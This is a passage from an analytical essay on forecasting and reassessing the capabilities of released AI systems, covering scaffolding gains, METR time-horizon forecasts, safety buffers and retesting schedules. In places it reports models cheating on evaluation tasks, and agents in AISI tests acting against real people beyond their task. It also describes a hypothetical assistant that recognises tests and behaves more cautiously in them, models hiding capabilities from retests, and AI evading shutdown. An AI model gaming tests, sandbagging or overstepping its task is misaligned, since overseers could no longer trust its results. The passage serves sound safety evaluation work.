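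Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what counts as the starting point. There is strong evidence that released models can do far more than they show in a generic test harness. An assessment that relied on such a harness was already too low on release day, and later scaffolds only reveal the error. There is much weaker evidence that outsiders can go far beyond the developer's own best scaffold. Showing this for Opus 5 would require comparing the Strands Agents harness with Anthropic's own, using the same weights and games. A harness may also contribute abilities of its own. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in an advanced harness that could execute code, the model wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games, and ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

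METR's null results do not settle how much scaffolding adds to dangerous capabilities. They cover only a few models, and the 2024 tasks mostly tested question answering and reasoning. METR did not design them to measure dangerous capabilities. AISI's cyber tests showed large gains from a bigger token budget alone, so other kinds of elicitation can have a large effect even when changing the scaffold has little. An assessor who has tested the developer's production scaffold with a generous budget can reasonably expect a moderate further gain from outside scaffolds, though a very large one is possible on tasks that nobody has yet tried hard to optimise for.

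### The share due to learning from use

All these comparisons divide improvement between weights and scaffold, but learning from use can sit on either side of that line. New weights may come from users' data, from practice problems the developer wrote, or from both. A new scaffold may include a memory full of text from earlier sessions. Isolating learning from use requires two further comparisons. Let *S*(*w*, *s*, *m*) be the score of a system with weights *w*, scaffold *s* and memory contents *m*. Then

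learning stored in memory = *S*(*w*, *s*, *m*) − *S*(*w*, *s*, empty),

learning stored in weights = *S*(*w*₁, *s*, empty) − *S*(*w*₀, *s*, empty),

where *w*₁ and *w*₀ come from two training runs that start from the same checkpoint and use the same amount of compute, but only the run for *w*₁ includes data from deployment.

Mirtaheri and colleagues made the memory comparison by testing a small open model with and without its stored attempts. Meta came close to the weights comparison by training the same checkpoint separately on newer and older user prompts, but both sets came from users, and Meta measured how much people chatted rather than the model's capability. Nobody has published either comparison for a leading model on cyberattacks, biology or automated research.

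ARC-AGI-3 shows how a four-way table can mislabel learning. An agent that retains its reasoning does better because it remembers what it has learned about the game, so the gain credited to the scaffold depends on learning during the test. An assessor would count that gain as learning from deployment only if the system carried what it learned into later sessions with users.

Outsiders lack most of the data they would need to separate learning from scaffolding. Providers tend to announce new weights and new software together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports that the new model and an updated Codex harness together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product. Dividing that speedup between model and harness would require a result for the old model in the new harness, or for the new model in the old one. API customers can sometimes get a missing result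 by running an old snapshot in a new scaffold. But they can't retrain the model with user data excluded, and they can't see what data the provider used. Many scores are also published without naming the scaffold, as the CORE-Bench team complains.

Public evidence is therefore not enough to estimate what percentage of the improvement comes from learning from use. The large, well-documented gains come from developers' training and from changes to scaffolds and settings. The measured gains from live training are modest, and those from memory come mostly from experiments in which an agent encounters the same environment or requests again. Learning from use could still account for a meaningful part of the improvement in some products, but this is hard to check because providers hold the data and rarely publish the comparison. For the capabilities that release decisions depend on, its share is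 unknown, and no published result shows that it is large.

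## Forecasting post-release gains at the time of release

An assessor cannot know at release how much a system will later gain from new training, better scaffolds or its own use, but the assessment has to allow for these gains. The most direct way is to test the system's capabilities more thoroughly before release, using several scaffolds, a large token budget and some fine-tuning, so that outsiders have fewer capabilities left to discover. This approach relies on later techniques resembling those the testers can already try.

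A safety margin allows for techniques that nobody has invented yet. If a coding assistant would become dangerous at a score of 60% on a set of cyber tasks, the developer could require extra safeguards once it scores 40%. The assessor has to assume that 20 percentage points is the largest plausible gain from later techniques.

An assessor can also extrapolate a trend, using how fast systems have improved so far to estimate how capable they will be in six months. This assumes that the pace will hold and that test results reflect the danger. The assessor can use the same trend to set an expiry date for the judgement, by estimating when systems will reach the threshold and choosing a date before then. This also assumes that someone will be able to redo the tests in time.

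### METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR used most of these methods in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. It asked whether this model, or anything OpenAI might develop in the following six months, could pose either of two dangers: making AI researchers more than ten times faster, or "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires resources, runs independently of people and evades shutdown. It did not assess misuse or help with weapons.

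On METR's software tasks, the model's time horizon at 50% success was 162 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. At 80% success, it was about 30 minutes.

METR also checked whether this figure was too low. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's, with a time horizon below an hour. METR had also marked the model down for cheating in 14 runs. Counting those runs as successes and leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised the estimate to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning.

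METR based its forecast on many random resamples of its data. Each resample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's past models and a time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR projected forward at that rate. It started the projections 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable model in-house. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. It thought that most other ways of extrapolating the trend would stay below 20 hours, and adopted that figure as its ceiling.

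METR then argued that even a model at the ceiling would not be capable enough to pose either danger. Such a model would still fail about half the time on tasks that take a programmer 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game from playing it. METR expected it to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long. A tenfold speed-up of research would need almost complete automation, because checking AI-written code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time it would have taken to write. Agents also did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from on-trend OpenAI agents over the next six months was very low.

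METR attached a large caveat to its projection because an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and because it had been making such projections for only about eight months. The conclusion also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, including one that OpenAI had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve performance.

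### The forecast and later results

METR went on to measure several models that came out during those months. These are its estimates at 50% success:

| Model | Developer | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min |
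| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | April 2026 | Probably at least 16 h |

All three OpenAI models measured less than half of the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected as a worst case. The gap is wider than it looks, because METR measured them with a revised set of tasks that raises its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 57 minutes. Raising the worst case in the same proportion would put it at about 19.6 hours.

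Anthropic's Mythos Preview probably passed the original worst-case figure. This does not refute METR's forecast, because METR had fitted its trend to OpenAI's models and made no prediction about Anthropic's, but the forecast would have misled anyone who applied it to leading models in general. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so nobody can tell whether Mythos Preview also passed 20 hours. The same page lists GPT-5.5, which came between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, among the models without a time horizon, so the record of OpenAI's progress also has a gap.

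The forecast also covered models OpenAI might have in-house, which its public releases reveal only after a delay. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. If OpenAI had a similarly capable model 60 days earlier, as METR's method allows for, that model existed by the end of April, when the forecast period ended. Whether it stayed under the forecast's ceiling depends on how cheating is scored, and METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. R&D World reports that Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, which is METR's standard rule, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

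The forecast held for the OpenAI models METR could measure well, but nobody can check it for the most capable model it may have covered.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a seven-week-old forecast that did worse. In January 2026, METR's long-run trend implied that the longest time horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, suspected that progress had sped up and guessed 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, Cotra already thought this guess looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the apparent jump could partly be noise.

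### Calculating an expiry date

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the time until it reaches a threshold is

time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / measured horizon).

The logarithm gives the number of doublings left before a model reaches the threshold. A model at a quarter of the threshold is two doublings away, so it would get there in 14 months if each doubling takes seven months, or in eight months if each takes four. As long as the trend holds, a safety margin can therefore be converted into an expiry date, and vice versa.

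Seven and four months are illustrative, though METR had estimated about these values for the long-run trend and for the more recent one when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Starting from 162 minutes, six months of growth gives

162 × 2^(6/7) ≈ 293 minutes, or 4.9 hours, with a seven-month doubling time, and

162 × 2^(6/4) ≈ 458 minutes, or 7.6 hours, with a four-month one.

The four-month doubling time gives 16.5 hours when applied to 350 minutes, the upper end of the confidence interval. This is more than METR's 13 hours 25 minutes, partly because it combines a pessimistic starting point with a fast pace, whereas METR took a percentile over all combinations of the two.

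METR has since revised its doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts them at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table shows how long each would take to bring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's successors to 20 hours, the level beyond which METR's argument no longer applies:

| Doubling time | Days to 20 hours from 162 minutes | Days to 20 hours from 350 minutes |
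|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 566 | 348 |
| 131 days | 378 | 233 |
| 89 days | 257 | 158 |

In the most pessimistic case, the judgement would have expired after 158 days, about three weeks short of six months. That case combines a starting point from the old tasks with a doubling time from the new ones. The doubling time on the old tasks since 2024 was 109 days, and using that instead gives 194 days. METR's six-month limit was therefore reasonable on the figures it had, but the margin was less than two weeks.

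### How errors change the date

A modest error in the measured horizon can move the date the formula gives by months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or almost five months at a four-month doubling time. This uncertainty is greatest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

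Scoring can matter far more for the newest models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to count cheating moves the estimate from 11.3 to 270 hours, about four and a half doublings, which would shift an expiry date by some 18 months. An expiry date needs a reliable starting measurement, which METR can no longer provide for the leading models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

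Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were only slightly harder for the systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizons of leading models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024. A doubling time fitted to those years may therefore be too short for a model that already handles tasks of several hours, which would make an assessment expire sooner than necessary.

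A change of pace would have the opposite effect, and there is evidence of one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (confidence interval 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding concerns a different company and a broad index of benchmark scores. But if OpenAI's pace had doubled in the same way, a four-month doubling time would have become two months, and 162 minutes would have grown to 21.6 hours in half a year instead of 7.6.

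Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their models complete. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap supports METR's decision to treat benchmark results as an upper bound on real work. The gap is less reassuring about attackers, because they can choose targets where success is easy to check, as it is on a benchmark.

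### Successive models and a single released model

METR's trend line connects different models, which is the method's main weakness for judging a released system. GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 each have their own weights, so the line puts a bound on the developer's next models but does not measure how a single model improves as people use it. This suited METR's purpose, since both of the dangers it studied could arise inside OpenAI before any release. Using the four-month doubling time to predict what outsiders will get out of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a different use of the trend.

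The trend may still work as a loose upper bound. A developer's next model usually combines better training with better software, and software alone should normally add less than both together. But the bound fails when a new scaffold produces a sudden jump with the same weights, as Strands Agents reported for Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. It can also be far too high if outsiders get only a small gain from scaffolding and then run out of ideas, because the model's time horizon will level off while the trend line keeps doubling.

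An assessor could measure the gain directly by keeping the release-day snapshot and retesting it on the same tasks after three, six and twelve months, each time with the best scaffold then available. METR's January 2026 revision came close to this by retesting 14 older models, but it also replaced or corrected many tasks. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes most of these differences to the task changes and to chance, so they do not measure a gain or loss in ability.

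METR also compared its old and new testing software on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured time horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and o3's fell from 94 to 78, both changes well within the confidence intervals. With METR's tasks, a real post-release gain of 20% or 30% would be hard to distinguish from this variation, so a series of this kind would need many more tasks, especially long ones.

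### Safety buffers in units of compute

A safety margin avoids the need to estimate a growth rate, but somebody still has to choose its size. Davidson and colleagues proposed such a margin, which they called a "safety buffer". Its size is hard to set because some of the gains in their survey were equivalent to a twenty-fold increase in training compute, and they did not know how the gains change as models grow. Some techniques work only once a model is large enough, so tests on a small model can make the buffer for a large one look more generous than it is.

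In 2024, Eli and Joel, working with the AI risk organisation SaferAI, tried to turn these results into a forecast of how fast such gains accumulate on a fixed model, which METR's trend does not measure. This rate matters most for models whose weights are public, stolen or leaked. Eli and Joel extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to look for a trend over time, but got only very rough growth rates, which they presented as partly guesswork. They mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that experiments were needed. Their priorities were to test how well techniques combine and to measure gains on dangerous tasks directly instead of converting average benchmark scores into compute.

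Anthropic had a similar problem with its own six-fold compute buffer. In 2024 it acknowledged that it could not confidently establish that a model was that far from danger. To do so, a company has to know the level of compute at which models become dangerous, but all the models it has tested are below that level.

Even a correctly measured six-fold buffer protects better against gradual progress than against sudden gains. If the compute behind a company's models grew four-fold a year, to take a round number, the buffer would last

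log(6) / log(4) ≈ 1.3 years.

A single technique worth a twenty-fold increase would use up the buffer on the day somebody published the technique, at least for tasks where it helps. A buffer therefore has to be larger than the biggest jump the assessor considers plausible, however slow the average pace has been.

### Gains that depend on use

All these methods assume that other people improve the released model from outside. A system that learns from use would undermine them, because its rate of improvement would depend on how many people use it and what they use it for. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* mentions continual learning as a possible breakthrough that could make progress faster than the current trend.

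Suppose a coding assistant would reach a cyber threshold after learning from 60 million relevant sessions. That would take six months at 10 million sessions a month, or one month at 60 million. At release, the provider can only estimate monthly sessions from a sales forecast. Nobody knows how many sessions are needed either, because the assistant has not yet learned from them. If a better assistant attracts more users, sessions will also accumulate faster as it improves.

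The content of the sessions matters as much as their number. An assistant may learn a lot about computer security if network administrators use it, but almost nothing if game designers do. More elicitation before release would not help, because testers cannot draw out knowledge the system has yet to acquire. Past gains from scaffolds are a poor guide to the size of the margin, and a doubling time fitted to models that stayed fixed after release need not apply to one that keeps changing. Cursor and Meta have reported modest gains from live training, with no sign so far of such rapid growth, but they did not measure dangerous skills.

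The best reply is that a provider can control how quickly learning reaches users. It can collect experience for a month, train one new version, test it, release it to a small share of users and only then to everyone. The gain no longer has to be predicted from adoption figures, because the provider can measure it at each step. It can also limit how far the system moves between full assessments. If no update has raised the time horizon by more than 10%, and the model is at half the threshold, then

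log(2) / log(1.1) ≈ 7.3,

so seven updates of that size would leave it just below the threshold and the eighth would take it over. Seven monthly updates last seven months. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, seven updates take a day and a half.

This works only if testing keeps up with training. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so a provider on a cycle as short as Cursor's would have to slow down or rely on quicker, cruder tests. Those tests would need to detect a 10% change, which is smaller than the difference METR found for Sonnet 4.5 between two sets of testing software. The next update could also exceed all past ones, since the system could learn something new from a month with an unusual kind of customer.

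Staged updates are still a better basis for a forecast than continuous ones, because they leave a series of fixed versions that an assessor can compare. But they cover only what the provider trains. An agent that stores notes on a customer's computer keeps learning between versions, at a pace the provider doesn't control and may not see.

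## The case for periodic reassessment and the objections to it

When nobody can forecast how much a released system will gain, its developer can measure it again later. The argument for making this a regular duty has six premises:

1. The release judgement concerns the system as tested.
2. The released system changes.
3. Some of the changes are large enough to alter the judgement.
4. Neither the developer nor outsiders will reliably notice them without testing.
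5. A retest would reveal them in time for someone to act.
6. The benefits justify the cost.

The premise that an assessment covers only what the testers tested is hard to dispute. The other premises depend on evidence, and some hold only for certain kinds of system.

### CodeBot, an assistant that learns from its users

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued for periodic reassessment in January 2026, using a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Six months later, no customer is using the weights that were assessed before release.

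The essay gives three ways the assessment could expire. CodeBot might become more capable by learning exploitation techniques from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons. It might also refuse less often. Some users respond to a refusal by saying they are testing their own network, and many of them are telling the truth, so a system trained to satisfy users learns to give way. The reward would not correct this, because an attacker who gets working malware would also be satisfied. Finally, CodeBot might learn to recognise tests by their formal wording or systematic probing and behave more cautiously in them than with customers, so repeating the original tests would find nothing wrong.

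The loss of refusals is the most plausible of these on current evidence, because OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that user ratings can push a model towards agreeing with users. There is no comparable evidence yet of a model learning hacking skills from its customers.

The essay concedes that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still far off. This still seems true of the most capable general models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release them as separate versions. It is no longer true of coding products, because Cursor trains both Tab and Composer, an agent much like CodeBot, on data from live use.

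The essay also excludes memory from its argument, because a provider can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is a good reason to treat weight updates as more serious. But agents with frozen weights have made large gains from stored notes and new scaffolds, so an assessment of a frozen CodeBot could become outdated well before version two.

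### Four proposed remedies

The essay suggests four policies and describes none of them as fully developed. One, drift bounds, would require a provider to reassess a model once it had moved a set distance from the tested version. It is hard to choose a distance that tracks danger. The text comparison that Gao and colleagues used is only a rough guide to skill, let alone danger. A bound on scores on dangerous tasks would be more useful, but someone would have to run those tasks to know whether the model had crossed it.

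Update logs would record what the model learned from deployment, which would help investigators trace a harmful change after an incident. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, a log would cover about 1,750 checkpoints a year.

The essay also proposes separating stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from components that learn. Ordinary training stores safety behaviour and everything else the model learns in the same weights. The closest existing arrangement is a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests and stays fixed while the model changes.

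Continuous certification would replace a single approval with monitoring that lets regulators see the model's behaviour in real time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something similar without a regulator. Independent evaluators would get employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff, assess continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The assessments would first cover model alignment and the monitoring and permissions of AI agents inside the company, so they would not by themselves provide new capability scores for released products.

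The essay expresses hope that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will eventually reduce the work of monitoring. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts, and they might see damage before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a fixed model, and according to the essay, researchers lack mature tools for following a feature through further training.

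### Gains large enough to change the judgement

A gain matters to the release decision only if it takes the system past a threshold the assessment had judged out of reach. Larger token budgets and better scaffolds have produced gains of that size without changes to the model's weights, including on AISI's cyber tasks. Retraining by third parties can also change a model considerably. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker et al., 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters retrained the open model Qwen3.5-397B for legal, tax and journalistic work. After three months of development, the model's average across the paper's tests had risen from 73.0% to 78.5%, and its score on a legal agent benchmark from 70.6% to 85.7%. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole programme cost about $40 million.

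About a third of the rise in the average comes from one test of political neutrality, which is not a capability. Chen, Parker and colleagues call their method continual learning, but the model learned from material the team had prepared rather than from its own deployment. As with Composer 2.5, an assessment of the original model would not cover the updated one.

The premise that capabilities grow after release is well supported for ordinary skills, and plausible but unproven for dangerous ones. No well-documented case exists of a released system crossing a danger threshold that its assessment had ruled out, though few published tests could have revealed one.

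### Safeguards that fail on an unchanged model

A release judgement can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5.1 depended partly on safeguards, which a new jailbreak can defeat at any time. In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, which it said supports continuous monitoring and updating.

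Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He considers a policy that blocks certain prompts, and a checker, which accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof of it. The set of prompts to block is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. Now take this statement about a prompt *x*:

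"Every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits."

There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a search program could try every prompt with every possible proof, in order of length, and output the first prompt whose proof the checker accepts. This program needs a fixed number of bits for its instructions and about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, which is only 20 bits when *n* is a million. For large *n*, it would be shorter than *n* bits and would output a prompt that no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

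Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any finite set of guardrails, but the theorem doesn't prove this. The unprovable statement is about the length of a prompt's shortest description, which a filter doesn't need to know to block the prompt. A filter that refused every request would stop every attack, though the product would be useless. Experience is better evidence that guardrails will be evaded in practice. People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and Vassilev cites research in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

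NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails against each one, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. This is a sound case for retesting safeguards, but it would apply equally to a model that never changed, so it has no bearing on whether a model becomes more capable after release. It also gives no rate at which safeguards fail, so a developer cannot use it to decide whether to retest monthly or yearly.

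*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a different proof, which does address systems that change. It argues that an algorithm may be able to certify a general AI at one fixed instant, but that no algorithm can guarantee the certificate still holds after the system changes itself. The result concerns guarantees that are never wrong, which capability assessments have never offered, and testers can gather new evidence about each new version. The proof counts against permanent certificates but does not favour any particular schedule for retesting.

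### Noticing a change without testing

Providers know when they change the weights, system prompt or tools of their own products, but it is harder for them to know the effect. OpenAI's review missed the sycophancy in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Complaints are an even poorer signal of capability gains, because customers have no reason to complain when an assistant gets better at finding vulnerabilities. Providers can monitor their own servers for misuse, but an outsider's scaffold may look like a series of ordinary requests, and nobody can monitor a downloaded model this way.

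Independent testers depend on the provider for access to anything beyond the public product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Under a retesting schedule that depends on goodwill, a provider could withhold access when it expects an unwelcome result.

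### Whether a retest comes in time

Companies now replace models so quickly that a model may no longer be important by the time it is retested. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so a retest after six months would have been due in June 2026. By then, the company had released at least three newer models.

However, customers keep using fixed snapshots of old models after new ones arrive, and published weights remain available indefinitely. An error in the old assessment can also carry over to the new one, because a relative assessment compares the new model with the older one. Suppose the older model scored 40% at release but now reaches 55% with a better scaffold. If testers approve its successor because it does only slightly better in the old setup, they again underestimate what a model can do with a better scaffold. But if the successor is stronger, just as easy to get and no better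 guarded, an attacker has little reason to choose the older model. Testers should then spend their time on the successor, using the best current scaffold.

Retesting an open model cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, so most of the protection has to come from a larger safety margin before publication. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in British regulation. Retesting hosted models can still give network defenders early warning. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a retest finds a new cyber skill in a hosted model, defenders may therefore have a few months before an open model matches it. The gap was six to ten months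 through most of 2025, so that period is shrinking.

A retest also fails if the model recognises it and hides what it can do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason that testing a finished model from outside is insufficient, and recommends giving evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this recommendation because it is preparing to do such work. The access would still help, because evaluators inside the company could compare the model's refusal rate in tests with its rate on similar requests from customers. A large difference would suggest that the test results are misleading.

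Repeated testing can also spoil the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a system that learns from its interactions would also learn from its evaluations, and might get better at passing them without becoming safer. A provider can avoid this by testing a frozen copy and keeping the test sessions out of its training data. It can also keep some tasks secret to compare results over time, and replace the others regularly. These measures do not stop tasks that people have published online from leaking into training data.

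Even a retest that finds no problems supports only a short forecast. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control of AI even over months, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to take control. The difficulty is smaller for a narrow skill, such as solving a fixed set of cyber tasks, but six months without a failed test still doesn't justify assuming that the next six will be safe.

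### The cost of testing again

AISI described three levels of testing in 2024. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests add custom elicitation and some expert attempts to break the safeguards, and take one to two weeks. The most thorough level can include studies of how much the model helps people, and takes several weeks. Testers move up a level when the quicker tests produce worrying or surprising results, so most retests need not be lengthy. AISI was unsure how well a light test predicts the result of a thorough one.

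Whether a retest is worthwhile depends on what it could prevent. Let *q* be the probability that the old judgement has become wrong, *d* the probability that the retest reveals this, and *H* the harm that the developer could then avert. The retest pays for itself if

*q* × *d* × *H* > cost.

Suppose a retest costs $100,000, the original judgement has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the retest has a 50% chance of revealing the error. The retest is then worth its cost only if catching the error would avert more than $10 million in harm. A serious attack on a large company could do that much damage. For a system with few users and no dangerous skills, the same retest would be a waste. False alarms add to the cost, since they may lead a provider to withdraw a useful product.

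Testing dangerous skills also carries risks. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, outside their assigned task. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its work around the end of September. A strict reassessment schedule would have required retests during the pause. Tighter controls may also make a test less like a real attack, so it could miss some of the capability it is meant to measure.

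*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to six-monthly reports on whether a company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is adequate. It says these reports would divert safety staff to "redundant documentation", and proposes requiring updates only after major shifts in a model's risk. The objection is fair for reports that restate old findings, but a new measurement is not redundant just because the result is the same. The paper also argues for limiting monitoring after release, and considers it enough for model providers to investigate reports from the companies that build on their models. Providers would then be less likely to notice the major shifts that are supposed to prompt an update.

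### Cheaper retests

One way to save money is to run a few benchmarks and predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores from 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model account for over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models share. In simplified form, their method predicts a score *s*, written as a fraction, from

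ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) ≈ *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ describe the model, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ describe the benchmark. Scores from older models supply the benchmark's numbers. A few scores from a new model are then enough to estimate its own two numbers and fill in the remaining scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release. With five known scores, the median error was 4.83 percentage points. In a separate test across the whole collection, the best five benchmarks gave a median error of 3.93 points and a cheaper set gave 4.55.

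Half of the predictions miss by more than the median error, so the method cannot reliably detect a five-point gain. It also assumes that a model's skills follow the usual pattern, whereas an assessor is looking for an unusual gain in one dangerous skill. The best five benchmarks cover science questions, broad academic knowledge, programming contests and abstract puzzles. A scaffold that made a model much better at attacking networks might leave all five scores unchanged. The method is more useful as an alarm for new weights. If the five scores move, testers should run the full danger tests, but those tests may still be needed if the scores hold steady.

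An assessor who has fully assessed an earlier checkpoint can also test only what has changed. This works best for a new tool. If an assistant gains a web browser, testers can rerun the tasks where browsing might help and keep the remaining results. This is harder with new weights, because training can affect skills that nobody meant to change. Chen, Parker and colleagues used a low-cost set of tests to check what their model had retained. Outside its professional fields, its score on long documents rose from 53.0% to 75.3%, while its coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%. They had not expected improvement outside the areas they focused on. After retraining, testers should therefore sample every kind of dangerous skill, even if most get only light testing.

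### When the first test should happen

A schedule that starts at release may start too late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, warns that rapid progress has outpaced several risk management practices and that risks now emerge during development. This implies that a model may need an assessment during training or when staff first use it, long before customers do. AISI offers the paper as a contribution to future standards and does not seek to impose requirements.

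OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) similarly calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang proposes a fixed wait before staff may use a new checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and grow to 90. The developer would first send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from the exact weights that would no longer match if the weights changed. A hash could also show whether a provider still serves the weights it tested, but not whether it has changed the scaffold or added a tool.

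### Dates, events and measured drift

A date, a listed event or a measured change can trigger reassessment. GovAI's quarterly reports follow the calendar. AISI lists events, such as added tools, as reasons for new tests. The Oxford essay's drift bounds depend on measurement. So does annawang's proposed waiting period, because it would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait.

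Suppose a hosted coding assistant scores 40% on a set of cyber tasks at release, and its developer considers 60% dangerous. In month two, the provider adds a web browser, which raises the score to 47%. In month four, a better scaffold raises it to 62%. The scaffold might come from the provider or from an outsider who publishes it online. Leaving aside the time that the tests take, the triggers would work as follows:

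| Trigger | Browser in month two | Provider's scaffold in month four | Outsider's scaffold in month four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every six months | Finds the gain in month six | Finds it in month six | Finds it in month six, if testers try that scaffold |
| Test every three months | Finds the gain in month three | Finds it in month six | Same |
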